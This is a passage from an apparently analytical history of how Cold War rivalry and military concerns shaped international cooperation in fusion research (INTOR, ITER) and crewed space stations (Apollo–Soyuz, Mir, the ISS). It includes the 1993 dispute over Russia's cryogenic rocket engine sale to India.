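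In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and for the next two years no fusion scientist traveled in either direction under the bilateral agreement. INTOR survived, perhaps because it was multilateral and cost little. When the visits resumed, the US government confined them to plasma theory, experimental physics and the equipment that experiments directly required. The Energy Department said it did this to avoid questions about sensitive technology and because it thought the United States had got less than its fair share from earlier engineering exchanges.

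The agreement came up for renewal in June 1983, and papers in the Reagan Library record the argument inside the US government in unusual detail. The Energy Department wanted to continue. It pointed out that Soviet scientists could read nearly everything American fusion researchers published, while Americans learned most of what they knew about Soviet work through the visits. The travel had never cost more than 0.17 percent of the fusion budget. The White House science office doubted that the exchanges had been worth much and worried that technology was leaking through them. The intelligence agencies saw a chance to learn about Soviet technology but wanted to restrict the visits to theory and data analysis. John Lenczowski, of the National Security Council staff, objected more broadly that renewal would encourage private exchanges that nobody could control and help make the Soviet government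 look legitimate.

President Reagan approved the renewal on the condition that officials from several agencies review each exchange, according to a memorandum of 23 June in another folder of the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* papers. His administration had let separate agreements on space, energy and general science expire in 1982 to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland. The State Department argued for keeping the fusion agreement because it let Washington tighten or relax the exchanges as relations changed. The department thus came close to admitting that relations with Moscow, rather than anything about fusion, set the level of cooperation.

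Distrust also made even harmless visits hard to arrange. In 1982, the Energy Department spent more effort arranging 11 fusion exchanges with the Soviet Union than arranging 56 with Japan.

In 1984 a committee of the National Academies considered whether the United States should share the cost of its next large fusion machines with other countries. The committee was not greatly concerned about technology transfer, because it considered any significant military use of magnetic fusion remote. The Soviet Union had already proposed that several countries build the next large tokamak together. Even so, the committee judged American collaboration with Moscow unlikely "in the current circumstances" and directed its recommendations at Europe and Japan. It added that fusion would be a suitable vehicle for cooperation if relations improved. The committee did not study the Soviet program in detail, so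 its judgment about Moscow rested mainly on its reading of US policy.

### From Paris to the Geneva summit

Western governments had meanwhile begun to discuss joint fusion projects without the Soviet Union, after the 1982 economic summit at Versailles. These talks had stalled, according to Evgeny Velikhov, who had led the Soviet fusion program since 1973. Velikhov had known Mikhail Gorbachev since they were students, and when Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, he saw an opportunity. He described what followed to Petrov (2015), in *Evgeny Velikhov*. Over dinner in Vienna, he suggested a joint reactor to Michael Roberts, the American fusion official, who was sure nothing would come of it. But Gorbachev liked the idea and took Velikhov to Paris that October to meet President François Mitterrand. Mitterrand took up the proposal at once, and Velikhov believed his recommendation helped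 put it on the agenda for Gorbachev's first meeting with Reagan.

Gorbachev had several reasons to want this. He needed relief from the cost of the Cold War, and fusion was one of the few fields in which Soviet scientists could work with any country as equals. The Soviet fusion program was also short of money and had to compete with breeder reactors for funding. Reagan's interest seems to have been mainly diplomatic. Roberts told Degitz he had heard that the president liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together for a time.

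The two leaders met in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985. The last of the 13 points in their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion, according to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*. William Martin, then executive secretary of the National Security Council, later called this the only tangible product of the summit. But the statement did not specify a machine or a sum of money, and it did not commit either side to build anything.

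### The case against

The Pentagon opposed the idea. Velikhov recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and especially his assistant secretary, Richard Perle, were completely against it, and that Perle asked him why the United States needed Soviet fusion. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, recalled "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room before the summit. Opponents there feared that the proposal would give the Soviet Union the secret of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. Newstead once ended an argument by pointing out that, unlike them, he had a doctorate in physics.

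That reply was unfair to the opponents, because fusion research did overlap with missile defense. Tokamaks heat their plasma with beams of fast neutral atoms and with high-power microwaves, and weapons researchers were interested in both. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1987 that many American scientists who had left fusion as its budget shrank were working on Strategic Defense Initiative projects, which suggests that their skills carried over. In 1989 the United States launched a small accelerator on a rocket to test a particle beam of the kind it hoped to use against missiles. Soviet physicists had invented both the type of accelerator and the type of ion source aboard, and American physicists had learned about them through open science. Soviet civil research had thus contributed to an American weapons program, whereas Perle had feared the reverse.

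The opponents also argued that building a machine together would give the Soviets know-how that they couldn't get from journals. Soviet physicists were strong in theory, but Soviet industry was weak at making complicated equipment work reliably, and years of work beside Western engineers might teach the Soviets how to do it. The Energy Department had lent this argument some support in 1983, when it admitted that an earlier exchange on fast breeder reactors favored the Soviet side, partly because it gave Soviet engineers access to American quality assurance methods. Perle wrote in 1986 that Soviet officials and agents had already exploited the openness of Western science to collect militarily useful information. If so, a project lasting decades would give them much better opportunities than a two-week visit.

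Supporters answered that most of these dangers were smaller than they seemed. Turning a tokamak's heating beam into a weapon would take so much further work that a country able to do it could probably have developed the beam itself. The United States was spending billions of dollars on that kind of conversion and had not finished. If a component was too sensitive, the partners could ask the Soviet Union to supply it, restrict access to it or design the machine without it. Supporters also pointed out that some of the valuable technology was originally Soviet, including the gyrotron, a powerful source of microwaves. Alvin Trivelpiece, the Energy Department's research director, told Congress that the partners could build the machine without violating Western allies' limits on exports to communist countries.

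The intelligence agencies' view of the 1985 proposal is harder to establish. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed the idea to Secretary of State George Shultz on 25 October. The notes in *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985) begin ten days later, when Trivelpiece warned the CIA that the energy secretary was about to call its director, William Casey. Casey later wrote that he took the call before seeing any memo on the subject, and that he passed on Trivelpiece's name so the agency's scientific and weapons analysts could contact him. Neither man objects to the reactor in the released text, but the CIA withheld a page, so this is very weak evidence that the agency had no objection.

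The two sides were partly arguing about different activities. For visits and published results, leakage (t) was low, since the Soviet Union could get most of the information from a library. Perle's case was stronger for joint construction, which would have involved more of the practical knowledge that worried him. The dispute was about the technologies around the tokamak, and neither side claimed that the tokamak itself would win a war.

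### Why the summit came 27 years after declassification

The gap doesn't refute the strong form of the hypothesis, because D fell before cooperation on a joint machine began, as the hypothesis predicts. But D stayed low for the whole period, so it can't explain why the exchanges grew in 1973, stopped in 1980 and led to a presidential statement in 1985. Those changes followed relations between the two governments fairly closely.

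Until the late 1970s, the national programs also had little to gain from pooling their resources, because each could still afford its own next machine. Congress authorized $215 million for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in 1975, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for members of Congress. The reactor-sized experiment that scientists wanted after that would cost well over $1 billion. So for roughly the first twenty years, the savings from pooling (S) were too small to justify the trouble, and rivalry was clearly the obstacle only between about 1980 and 1985.

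Gorbachev's arrival and the warmer relations that followed explain the timing of joint fusion research much better than D does. The relevant technologies plausibly became more decisive in 1983, when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative and beams and microwaves acquired a new military use. That rise in D would have made joint fusion research look more dangerous, yet the two leaders endorsed it two years later.

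The order of events fits the hypothesis better. The two sides exchanged results in 1958, moved on to loose joint design in 1978, and pooled resources last. However, cautious organizations usually begin any expensive project this way.

### A design that committed nobody

At their next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, the two governments brought in Japan and Euratom. Representatives of the four parties met in Vienna in March 1987 and chose the name ITER. The United States had proposed that they spend three years on a conceptual design, with supporting research, and decide later whether to build the reactor.

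The Office of Technology Assessment examined this plan later the same year. It concluded that the most significant issue for the United States in jointly building and operating a reactor was the possible transfer of militarily relevant technology. Agencies disagreed about how serious the danger was, and the office expected that only a president could settle the matter. It added that the partners could protect secrets by using older technology, but that the machine would then be less capable and the American fusion program might no longer want it.

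Separating design from construction avoided the dispute for a while. Under the American proposal, the partners would design a machine together but not jointly develop its technology, so Soviet engineers would learn little about manufacturing a beam source or a microwave tube. INTOR had worked on the same principle for years without threatening American security. The new project was more serious, with full-time teams, a schedule and shared research. A finished design would also let officials assess the military risk of particular components instead of arguing about fusion in general.

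The plan was also cheap. The conceptual phase would cost an estimated $150–200 million, of which the United States would pay $15–20 million a year. The four parties worked on it from 1988 to 1990.

Postponement turned out better than its supporters could have known. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia took its place in the project. In 1992 the parties began a much larger engineering design phase, which was to end in July 1998 with a decision on construction. By that time the military objection had almost vanished from the American debate. Perle's argument about working side by side for decades had lost its force because the rivalry behind it had faded, though nobody had refuted it.

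### How the United States left a project nobody feared

In 1998 Congress ordered the Energy Department to leave ITER, although the collaboration should have been easy in the 1990s. D was low, and r was lower than at any time since 1945. An international team of about 150 scientists and engineers, with many more working at laboratories in their home countries, was producing detailed drawings. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives had called the collaboration a model for large scientific projects.

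Money was the main reason. The Issues in Science and Technology article estimated that ITER would cost about $10 billion in 1995 dollars to build and $500 million a year to run. Supporting research during the design phase would cost another $850 million. The US fusion budget had been shrinking since the oil crisis receded. The figures in the table come from Rowberg.

| US fiscal year | What happened in fusion | Magnetic fusion budget ($ million) | In 2000 dollars ($ million) |
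|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Geneva conference opens the field | 28 | 167 |
| 1970 | British team measures T-3 | 29 | 126 |
| 1977 | US spending peaks after inflation | 312 | 815 |
| 1980 | Exchanges stop after Afghanistan | 355 | 724 |
| 1986 | Geneva summit | 383 | 564 |
| 1988 | ITER conceptual design begins | 335 | 464 |
| 1992 | ITER engineering design begins | 337 | 399 |
| 1996 | Congress cuts the program | 244 | 263 |
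| 1999 | United States leaves ITER | 230 | 235 |

An equal four-way split of the $10 billion cost over ten years would have required $250 million a year from the United States, more than its entire fusion budget. American officials had already cut their yearly contribution to the design from a promised $85 million to $55 million, and they told their partners informally that they might also pay $55 million a year toward construction, about 5 percent of the cost. The United States also said it would not offer a site. Its partners could hardly commit to the machine while one of the four founders was so reluctant, and their delay then became one of the reasons Congress gave for leaving.

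Congress questioned whether the other partners were willing and able to meet their commitments, and whether the tokamak was the most promising design. The second doubt had a scientific basis. In 1996 two American theorists, William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther, had predicted that turbulence would make ITER's plasma lose heat much faster than its designers expected. Other physicists disputed this, and an American panel of about 80 scientists and engineers called the design sound. But the argument made it harder to ask for billions of dollars. Congress said it was not rejecting international cooperation in fusion as such.

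The expected security loss in the previous section's inequality had fallen almost to zero, but the project still failed the test for the United States because the benefits had fallen too. A joint machine saves a country money only if that country would otherwise build something similar alone. Congress had turned down new American tokamaks twice in a decade and had no intention of paying for an ITER of its own, so joining would have been a new expense, even with the cost shared.

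The security benefit of including Moscow (N) had probably shrunk as well. In 1985 a joint reactor was a way for two hostile superpowers to show that they could work together, which apparently attracted Reagan. By 1998 Americans and Russians were about to assemble a space station together, so they no longer needed fusion to show that they could cooperate. If this is right, the end of the rivalry removed both an obstacle to ITER and one of the main political reasons for it. The evidence that it removed a political reason is mostly circumstantial, because members of Congress argued about budgets and physics, not about the project's earlier diplomatic value.

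The same National Academies committee that thought military uses remote warned in 1984 that other countries regarded the United States as an "unreliable partner". It blamed American commitments that changed with each annual budget, whereas the European Community planned its fusion spending five years at a time. Officials had worried for years about whether Moscow could be trusted with the project, but Russia stayed in when the United States withdrew.

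### A smaller machine and a fight over where to put it

Europe, Japan and Russia kept going and redesigned ITER, accepting lower performance to reduce its cost. The 1998 design would have produced 1,500 megawatts of fusion power and was meant to reach ignition, when a plasma heats itself without outside help. The design the partners approved in 2001 would cost about half as much, but it would produce a third of the power and always need some external heating. The lower cost made it easier for a hesitant government to join.

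In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin ITER. It returned as a junior partner, offering to pay about a tenth of the cost. China entered the negotiations at around the same time, and South Korea followed in the middle of the year. More members meant a smaller share of the cost for each, which is probably a large part of why the project revived. The United States was now preparing to build a reactor with China, a possible future rival, yet hardly anyone raised the military objections that had dominated discussion in the Situation Room in 1985.

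The partners then spent a year and a half arguing about the site. Canada and Spain had also made offers, but by the end of 2003 two candidates remained, Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. When ministers met that December, Russia and China backed the European Union and its French site, while the United States and South Korea backed Japan. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was punishing France for opposing that year's invasion of Iraq, but American officials said they preferred Rokkasho on technical grounds. The dispute was the hardest to settle in ITER's history, though it was between two friendly governments, and it concerned prestige, contracts and jobs. At one point the European Union threatened to go ahead without Japan.

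The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted in 1987 that choosing a site would be a serious problem. Europe's joint tokamak, JET, had nearly collapsed during two and a half years of argument over its location. The office also expected that neither superpower would accept a reactor in the other's country, which left Europe and Japan as the likely hosts.

In Moscow in June 2005, the parties agreed to build the reactor at Cadarache and to compensate Japan for losing the bid to host it. Japan would contribute about a tenth of the cost but receive about a fifth of the staff positions, and the European Union would pass some of its manufacturing contracts to Japanese companies. Europe also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to share the cost of smaller fusion projects in Japan, worth nearly €700 million in total. India joined that December.

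On 21 November 2006, in Paris, the seven members signed the agreement to build ITER. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation over the machine's lifetime to cost a similar amount. Full pooling began 48 years after the Geneva conference opened the field and 15 years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

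## How Freedom and Mir-2 became one station

Magnetic fusion never produced a weapon, but crewed space stations began partly as military projects. In the 1960s both superpowers planned to send officers into orbit to photograph each other's territory, and the Soviet Union did so. Both then gave up because uncrewed satellites were better at it. By 1993, when the United States and Russia agreed to build a station together, crewed stations had lost their military value, but the rockets that launched them had not, and the Russian companies that made those rockets also made missile parts. This makes the merger a harder case for the decisiveness hypothesis than ITER.

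### Why soldiers left orbit

The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the Manned Orbiting Laboratory in December 1963. Officially, its air force crews would find out how people could be useful to the military in space. Their real, secret purpose was to photograph the Soviet Union in finer detail than any existing satellite could, according to *History of MOL*, published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Two astronauts would live aboard for 30 days and aim a large camera called DORIAN, meant to show objects as small as 10 centimeters across.

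Electronics often failed in orbit at the time, so it seemed reasonable to send someone who could pick out targets and work around faults. But in May 1966, on the advice of a committee of scientists, the program added a version that could fly without a crew. The Space Review's *Diamonds and DORIANS* describes a study of what astronauts contributed, which a group of air force officers finished the same month. The officers, who worked for the program and so had a stake in the answer, concluded that an automatic system would fail often at first and never match a crewed one's reliability. Two months later the air force launched the first Gambit-3, a new type of uncrewed satellite that probably aimed to show objects of about 30 centimeters. More followed every two months or so, and engineers kept improving the satellites until they rivaled what DORIAN had promised.

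Meanwhile the laboratory's estimated cost doubled, from $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion, and its first crewed flight slipped from 1968 to 1972. The astronauts were a large part of the expense. The camera took more than half of the budget on most reconnaissance satellites, but the laboratory's camera, DORIAN, took perhaps a third. In the spring of 1969 President Nixon decided to keep the laboratory and cancel Hexagon, an uncrewed satellite that photographed wide areas in less detail. The CIA's director and the deputy defense secretary persuaded him to do the reverse, because Hexagon's photographs would let analysts count Soviet missiles and so make arms control possible. Nixon cancelled the laboratory that June, after the program had spent $1.56 billion without flying a crew.

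The Soviet counterpart was Almaz ("diamond"), which the designer Vladimir Chelomei proposed in 1964. The Soviet government saw it as a response to the American laboratory, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Three Almaz stations reached orbit between 1973 and 1976, disguised as civilian Salyut stations. The first lost pressure before anyone boarded it, and the other two housed three crews for about two and a half months in all. One carried an aircraft cannon for self-defense, and ground controllers fired it after the crew had left. An onboard camera took pictures of the Brooklyn Bridge sharp enough to show the makes of the cars.

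The problem with Almaz was its crews. The station passed over interesting places at different hours each day, so the cosmonauts slept irregularly, and with only two aboard they could hardly work in shifts. Fatigue contributed to the illness that cut short a mission in 1976. The cosmonauts spent much of their time eating, sleeping and maintaining the station, and life support took up room that could have held instruments. A Russian military history concluded that the crews slowed the delivery of intelligence. The government ended the crewed program in June 1978, when a new generation of uncrewed satellites was starting to perform well. The decision wasn't purely technical, because Chelomei's feud with the defense minister and the cost of the Buran shuttle also hurt Almaz. But the United States had reached the same conclusion under very different politics, and according to The Space Review,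 nobody has flown an operational military mission with astronauts since.

By 1978 at the latest, crewed stations had lost their military decisiveness (D) because another system had taken over their task. Civilian stations also used the military hardware. The first Salyut used an Almaz hull, and the ISS module Zvezda descends from that station. Zarya descends from the cargo ship Chelomei designed to supply Almaz.

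A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead across an ocean. The Soyuz launcher came from the first intercontinental missile, and the Proton, which launched Zarya and Zvezda, began as a design for a very large one. According to NASA, when President Kennedy suggested in 1961 that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, Khrushchev decided it would be impractical because the boosters would have military uses. By the 1990s each side had so many missiles that learning more about rockets would have changed little between them, but the same knowledge was still very valuable to a country with no long-range missiles.

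### Apollo–Soyuz

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit for two days. At the time, both governments were fitting their missiles with multiple warheads. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed on the flight in May 1972 to demonstrate détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers.

The engineers first considered docking a Soyuz with Skylab, the American station. Docking then worked by pushing a probe on one craft into a socket on the other, so one side would have had to redesign its ship to fit its partner's. Soviet officials refused, partly because they would have had to reveal sensitive details of their spacecraft and might have got nothing comparable in return. The solution was a mechanism with two matching halves, either of which could take the active role (Jenks, *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, 2021).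 A separate docking module served as an airlock, since Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen and the cosmonauts breathed something close to ordinary air. Apart from this module, both sides flew their usual spacecraft with minor changes, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*.

Apollo–Soyuz was a small case of pooling, since both states put hardware and crews into a flight that neither controlled alone. They shared the design of the docking mechanism, flight procedures and crew training, but not their rockets or the inner workings of their spacecraft. Soviet officials drove the American commander, Thomas Stafford, around for three hours so that he wouldn't know where mission control was. When he returned in the 1990s, it turned out to be down the hall from an office he had visited. Stafford thought the Americans had learned more than the Soviets, mainly because they had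 known so little to begin with.

So rivals could work together in space even when rivalry (r) was high and their rockets still decided wars, provided that leakage (t) was very low. The tradeoff was that the flight saved either side almost no money, and each could have flown its own mission without the other.

In May 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study a more useful mission, in which the future American shuttle would visit a Salyut station, and to consider an international station later. President Carter's administration, worried about technology transfer and Soviet human rights abuses, had dropped the docking talks by late 1978. The Soviet Union had ended the crewed Almaz program in June of that year. Cooperation on crewed stations therefore collapsed in the same year that the stations lost their last military role, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect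 from the hypothesis.

### A refusal in 1991 and an agreement in 1992

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Moscow in July 1991 and agreed that an astronaut would visit Mir and a cosmonaut would fly on the shuttle. The Soviet government also wanted the shuttle to dock with Mir, but the Americans refused, reportedly because officials in the defense, state and commerce departments were concerned about security and technology transfer. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment written for NASA, describes these negotiations in detail. In June 1992, at a summit in Washington with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, Bush agreed to a docking in 1994 or 1995.

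The shuttle and Mir were practically the same machines as 11 months earlier, so neither D nor t could have changed much. But the Soviet Union no longer existed. This is about as clean a comparison as the history of the two projects offers, and it suggests that r changed.

The Soviet collapse also gave Washington a new reason to cooperate. American intelligence agencies thought that Russian laboratories short of money might sell missile and nuclear expertise to hostile governments. Brian Dailey, who ran the White House's National Space Council, feared a "hemorrhaging of technology" to countries with less peaceful plans. In the earlier inequality, the security benefit of including the partner (N) rose just as r fell.

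Besides one docking, the 1992 agreement called for studies of how Russian technology might help Freedom, and NASA hired Energia, the main Russian company for human spaceflight, to carry them out. In July, 17 American aerospace firms visited 40 Russian organizations to look for business. When Bush left office in January 1993, each country still planned to build its own station.

### Two stations in trouble

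NASA had put Freedom's cost at $8 billion in 1984. By 1993 it had spent about $11 billion, largely on successive designs. The station had also lost its purpose. In his December 1993 essay *Ralpha*, the analyst John Pike argued that Reagan had wanted it to show Western superiority and solidarity. After the Cold War, supporters fell back on scientific and commercial benefits that few scientists believed in. Pike favored the merger, so he had a reason to describe Freedom as doomed, but Congress did come close to canceling it.

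NASA had a more practical worry. By its own estimate, each shuttle flight had a 1 in 78 chance of catastrophe, and it planned 80 flights in the decade. If flights fail independently, the chance of losing at least one shuttle was

1 − (77/78)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. Only the shuttle could reach Freedom, so an accident might have stranded the whole program. Russian rockets would offer another way up. This turned out to be valuable insurance: after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Russian craft alone carried crews and supplies to the ISS for more than two years.

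Russia still intended to replace Mir with Mir-2, but it had money problems. Prices were rising by several hundred percent a year, and suppliers were withholding parts in the hope of being paid more later. In the autumn of 1993, a factory failed to deliver rocket engines on time, and the crew aboard Mir had to stay two months longer than planned. The engineering was in better shape. Pike pointed out that Russia launched more spacecraft that year than the rest of the world combined and had half as many failures as the United States.

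The Russians proposed the merger. On 16 March 1993 Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, and Yuri Semenov, head of Energia, wrote to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, suggesting that a "unification" of the two countries' efforts could save billions of dollars.

### From Vancouver to a margin of one vote

President Clinton's budget director, Leon Panetta, wanted to cancel Freedom, but in March 1993 Clinton told NASA to produce a cheaper design instead. The White House also wanted something striking to offer Yeltsin at his first summit with Clinton. In *Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Federation*, Secretary of State Warren Christopher (1993) told Clinton that Russia's transformation was the most important foreign policy problem of his presidency. Yeltsin was fighting a parliament that wanted to remove him, and Washington had decided to back him.

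At Vancouver on 3 and 4 April, the two presidents discussed $1.6 billion in American aid. They also set up a commission on energy and space under Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. Clinton's science adviser then told NASA to give Russian technology full consideration, but within days he had to explain that nobody had decided to build the station around it. The administration, Congress and the foreign partners disagreed about how much to depend on Russia. Russian engineers came to Washington to help with the redesign and went home frustrated in early May.

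NASA's redesign team presented three options in June, none of which relied much on Russian hardware. The most important step toward cooperation with Russia was an outside review panel's recommendation that the station's orbit be tilted 51.6 degrees to the equator, as Almaz's had been. Freedom was to fly at 28.8 degrees, which suited launches from Florida. A rocket fired due east enters an orbit tilted by the latitude of its launch site, and reaching a smaller tilt takes a great deal of fuel. Baikonur, the Russian launch site in Kazakhstan, lies at about 46 degrees north, so Russian rockets could hardly have reached Freedom with a useful load. At 51.6 degrees the shuttle could carry less, but both countries could reach the station.

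The National Security Council's *President's Decision Meeting on Space Station* (1993), an internal memo from mid-June, records that Clinton chose a simplified version of Freedom and wanted to stress a future partnership with Russia, including the higher orbit, the Proton rocket and the Soyuz capsule as a lifeboat. Unnamed participants urged caution about Russia's role "until proliferation issues are satisfactorily resolved", a reference to Russia selling missile technology to other countries. In 1983 officials had worried about what Soviet scientists might learn from American fusion laboratories, but the memo mentions no such fear about the station.

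Clinton announced his choice on 17 June. The station would cost $16.5 billion from 1994 until a crew could live aboard permanently, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Space Station Will Not Be "Canned"* (1993). The administration said this would save at least $4 billion over five years. Six days later the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against ending the program.

### The rocket engines for India

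The "proliferation issues" in the memo mainly concerned one contract. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation had ordered two rocket stages from Glavkosmos, the trading company of the Soviet space industry, along with the knowledge and equipment to build more in India. The stages had cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen kept extremely cold. These engines give more thrust per kilogram of propellant than others, and India wanted them to lift communications satellites to high orbits. Logsdon and Millar date the contract to 1992, but the earlier date is probably right, because Yeltsin said in Vancouver that the Soviet Union had signed the deal.

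Reports of its value differ widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) gave an estimate of $350 million, the figure most often quoted at the time. An opinion piece in the Indian magazine The Week gives 2.35 billion rupees, or $120 million, a conversion that roughly matches the exchange rate of early 1991. An American official said the engines alone might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each. At that price, two engines would make up at most 5 percent of even the lower total, so India was paying almost entirely for know-how.

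The United States said that the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among states, begun in 1987, to limit exports of missile technology. Members apply common guidelines through their own export laws. The guidelines rule out nearly all sales of large rocket engines, which they define by total impulse, or thrust multiplied by burning time. The threshold is 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Russian stage held 12.5 tonnes of propellant, and such engines expel it at about 4,500 meters per second, so its total impulse was

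12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds

or about 50 times the limit.

Russia had not joined the MTCR, though Washington believed Moscow had promised to honor the agreement's spirit. Russian and Indian officials argued that the engine was useless for war, and they were largely right. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so crews have to fuel the rocket shortly before launch, but a missile must stand ready for months. The Week notes that no country has ever fielded a missile that uses this fuel. The United States had a stronger case about the manufacturing know-how, some of which could be applied to other rockets. American officials also stressed that India had nuclear weapons and was in a dangerous confrontation with Pakistan.

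A 1990 US law required sanctions, so in May 1992 the Bush administration barred trade with both Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency for two years. The sanctions did not stop the sale, and the Clinton administration inherited the dispute.

In Vancouver, Yeltsin told Clinton that Russia could not "go back completely" on the deal, according to a record of their talks held by the Clinton Presidential Library. He reportedly offered to cancel it if the United States made up the lost income. The Americans replied that a place on the station and access to the commercial satellite launch market should be reward enough. The United States controlled that access because most communications satellites were American or contained American parts, and so needed an export license to reach Baikonur.

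Chernomyrdin's visit to Washington, planned for June, fell through when it became clear that the two sides could agree on nothing while the engine sale to India stood. The United States threatened sanctions on many more Russian organizations, which would have shut Russia out of the launch market, but delayed the sanctions until 15 July so that Clinton and Yeltsin could talk in Tokyo on the 10th. On the day of the deadline, Russia agreed to follow the MTCR's rules and to deliver finished engines to India without the technology to make them. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station.

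Russia told India that unforeseen circumstances prevented it from fulfilling the contract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that the retreat caused an uproar in Moscow. The speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, said that scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace". Glavkosmos insisted that Koptev had no authority to make the concession, and that it had already handed over about 80 percent of the technology. An American diplomatic source said that India couldn't complete the engines without the rest. Parliament claimed the right to review the decision, but Yeltsin dissolved parliament in September and sent tanks against it in October. Russia formally suspended the contract that month.

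Later events suggest the American source was right about the engines. India first launched a rocket with a Russian cryogenic stage in 2001, and its own cryogenic stage didn't work in flight until 2014. But the delay probably did little to restrain Indian missiles. By 2012 India had tested a missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometers that used solid fuel rather than a cryogenic engine.

### The September and December accords

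With the sale settled, Chernomyrdin came to Washington. On 2 September 1993 he and Gore signed an agreement on missile exports, another that let Russia into the commercial launch market, and a third that set out three phases of cooperation in human spaceflight. American shuttles would first make more flights to Mir. The two countries would then join a Russian module to an American laboratory in orbit, and finally complete a permanent station with the other partners.

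The United States also agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years. Under the final contract, this paid for up to ten shuttle dockings and a total of 24 months aboard Mir for American astronauts. The longest previous stay in space by an American was 84 days, on Skylab. In April, the United States had reportedly declined to compensate Russia for the income it would lose on the Indian contract. The $400 million it agreed to five months later was more than the highest estimate of that contract's value, but it paid for real services.

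On 1 November the two agencies published a detailed plan. The joint station would have six crew members instead of the four planned for the American station alone, a quarter more room, and a permanent crew two years sooner, according to the American Institute of Physics' *"Ralpha" Space Station Plan Takes Flight* (1993). Goldin estimated that it would save the United States $3 billion to $4 billion, mostly because construction would be faster. These forecasts were too optimistic. Zvezda arrived more than two years late because the Russian government didn't pay for it on time, and assembly, which was supposed to end in 2001, lasted until 2011.

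Congress was uneasy about using the station as a tool of foreign policy. The American Institute of Physics' *New Role for Space Station* (1993) reported that at hearings in October, some members of the House space subcommittee saw Russian participation as the powerful justification the program had always lacked. Others doubted that a country in such turmoil could be relied on. Clinton won over congressional leaders at a White House meeting on 29 November, where he described the project as a chance to turn Cold War missiles into transport vehicles for the station. Canada, Japan and the European partners, who had joined Freedom under the 1988 agreement, had little role in drafting the plan. They formally invited Russia on 6 December, and Chernomyrdin accepted in Moscow ten days later.

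In June 1994 the House voted for the station again, this time by more than 100 votes. Logsdon and Millar credit the Russian partnership. The station had also become cheaper, but the margin grew so much in one year that the partnership probably accounts for much of the increase.

### Reasons beyond engineering

Leaving aside what Russia could do for the station itself, Logsdon and Millar list five American reasons for the partnership:

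- to give Russian scientists and engineers civilian work, so that they wouldn't take jobs on projects that harmed American interests
- to give Russia's government and companies a reason to obey the MTCR and similar rules
- to build ties between the two countries' aerospace elites, based on Western values
- to bring hard currency into the Russian economy and show support for Yeltsin and his reforms
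- to help Russia keep its human spaceflight program, one of the emblems of its status as a great power

The first two reasons applied only because rocket technology was still dangerous. If missiles had mattered as little in war as crewed stations did, officials in Washington would not have cared where unemployed Russian rocket engineers found work. The other three reasons were about keeping r low by making Russia richer, friendlier and less humiliated.

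The list also helps explain why the money went to space and not to another struggling Russian industry. Energia and Khrunichev, the companies with the most to gain from a joint station, also built military spacecraft and missile parts, so paying them for station work got money to the people Washington worried about most.

### Did the partnership curb missile exports?

Logsdon and Millar put this question to ten specialists on Russia and security policy, who wrote papers for a workshop in December 2000. Most of them thought the partnership had helped. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department, trained staff at many of its 104 facilities and recently turned down a contract with Taiwan. Hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors had been publicly linked to serious violations. Companies without Western contracts had more often looked for customers in the countries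 that worried Washington. The US government thought Russia's nuclear industry had behaved much worse than its space industry.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the station caused the good behavior. The firms that won American contracts had the most to sell in the West, so they had reasons to behave well even without a station. NASA paid for the assessment, and at least one participant, Rose Gottemoeller, had worked on the policy at the White House in 1993. The editors acknowledged that nobody had seriously tried to measure the effect.

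One participant thought the effect was "hardly significant". The station could employ only a small part of Russia's rocket industry, and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and easy to find elsewhere. Another argued that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of scientists moving abroad because doing so brought in Western money. Even supporters of the partnership did not expect it to end Russia's profitable relationship with Iran. Soyuz technology had also reached China without the United States noticing, and one specialist called China's new Shenzhou spacecraft clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz.

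The participants also discussed whether American money was keeping Russia's military space industry alive. Some of it probably was, since by then Russia had very few purely military satellites. One specialist worried more about Russian weakness, because the country's missile-warning system was deteriorating and might raise a false alarm. Another thought supporting the industry was worth the risk.

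### The Iran Nonproliferation Act

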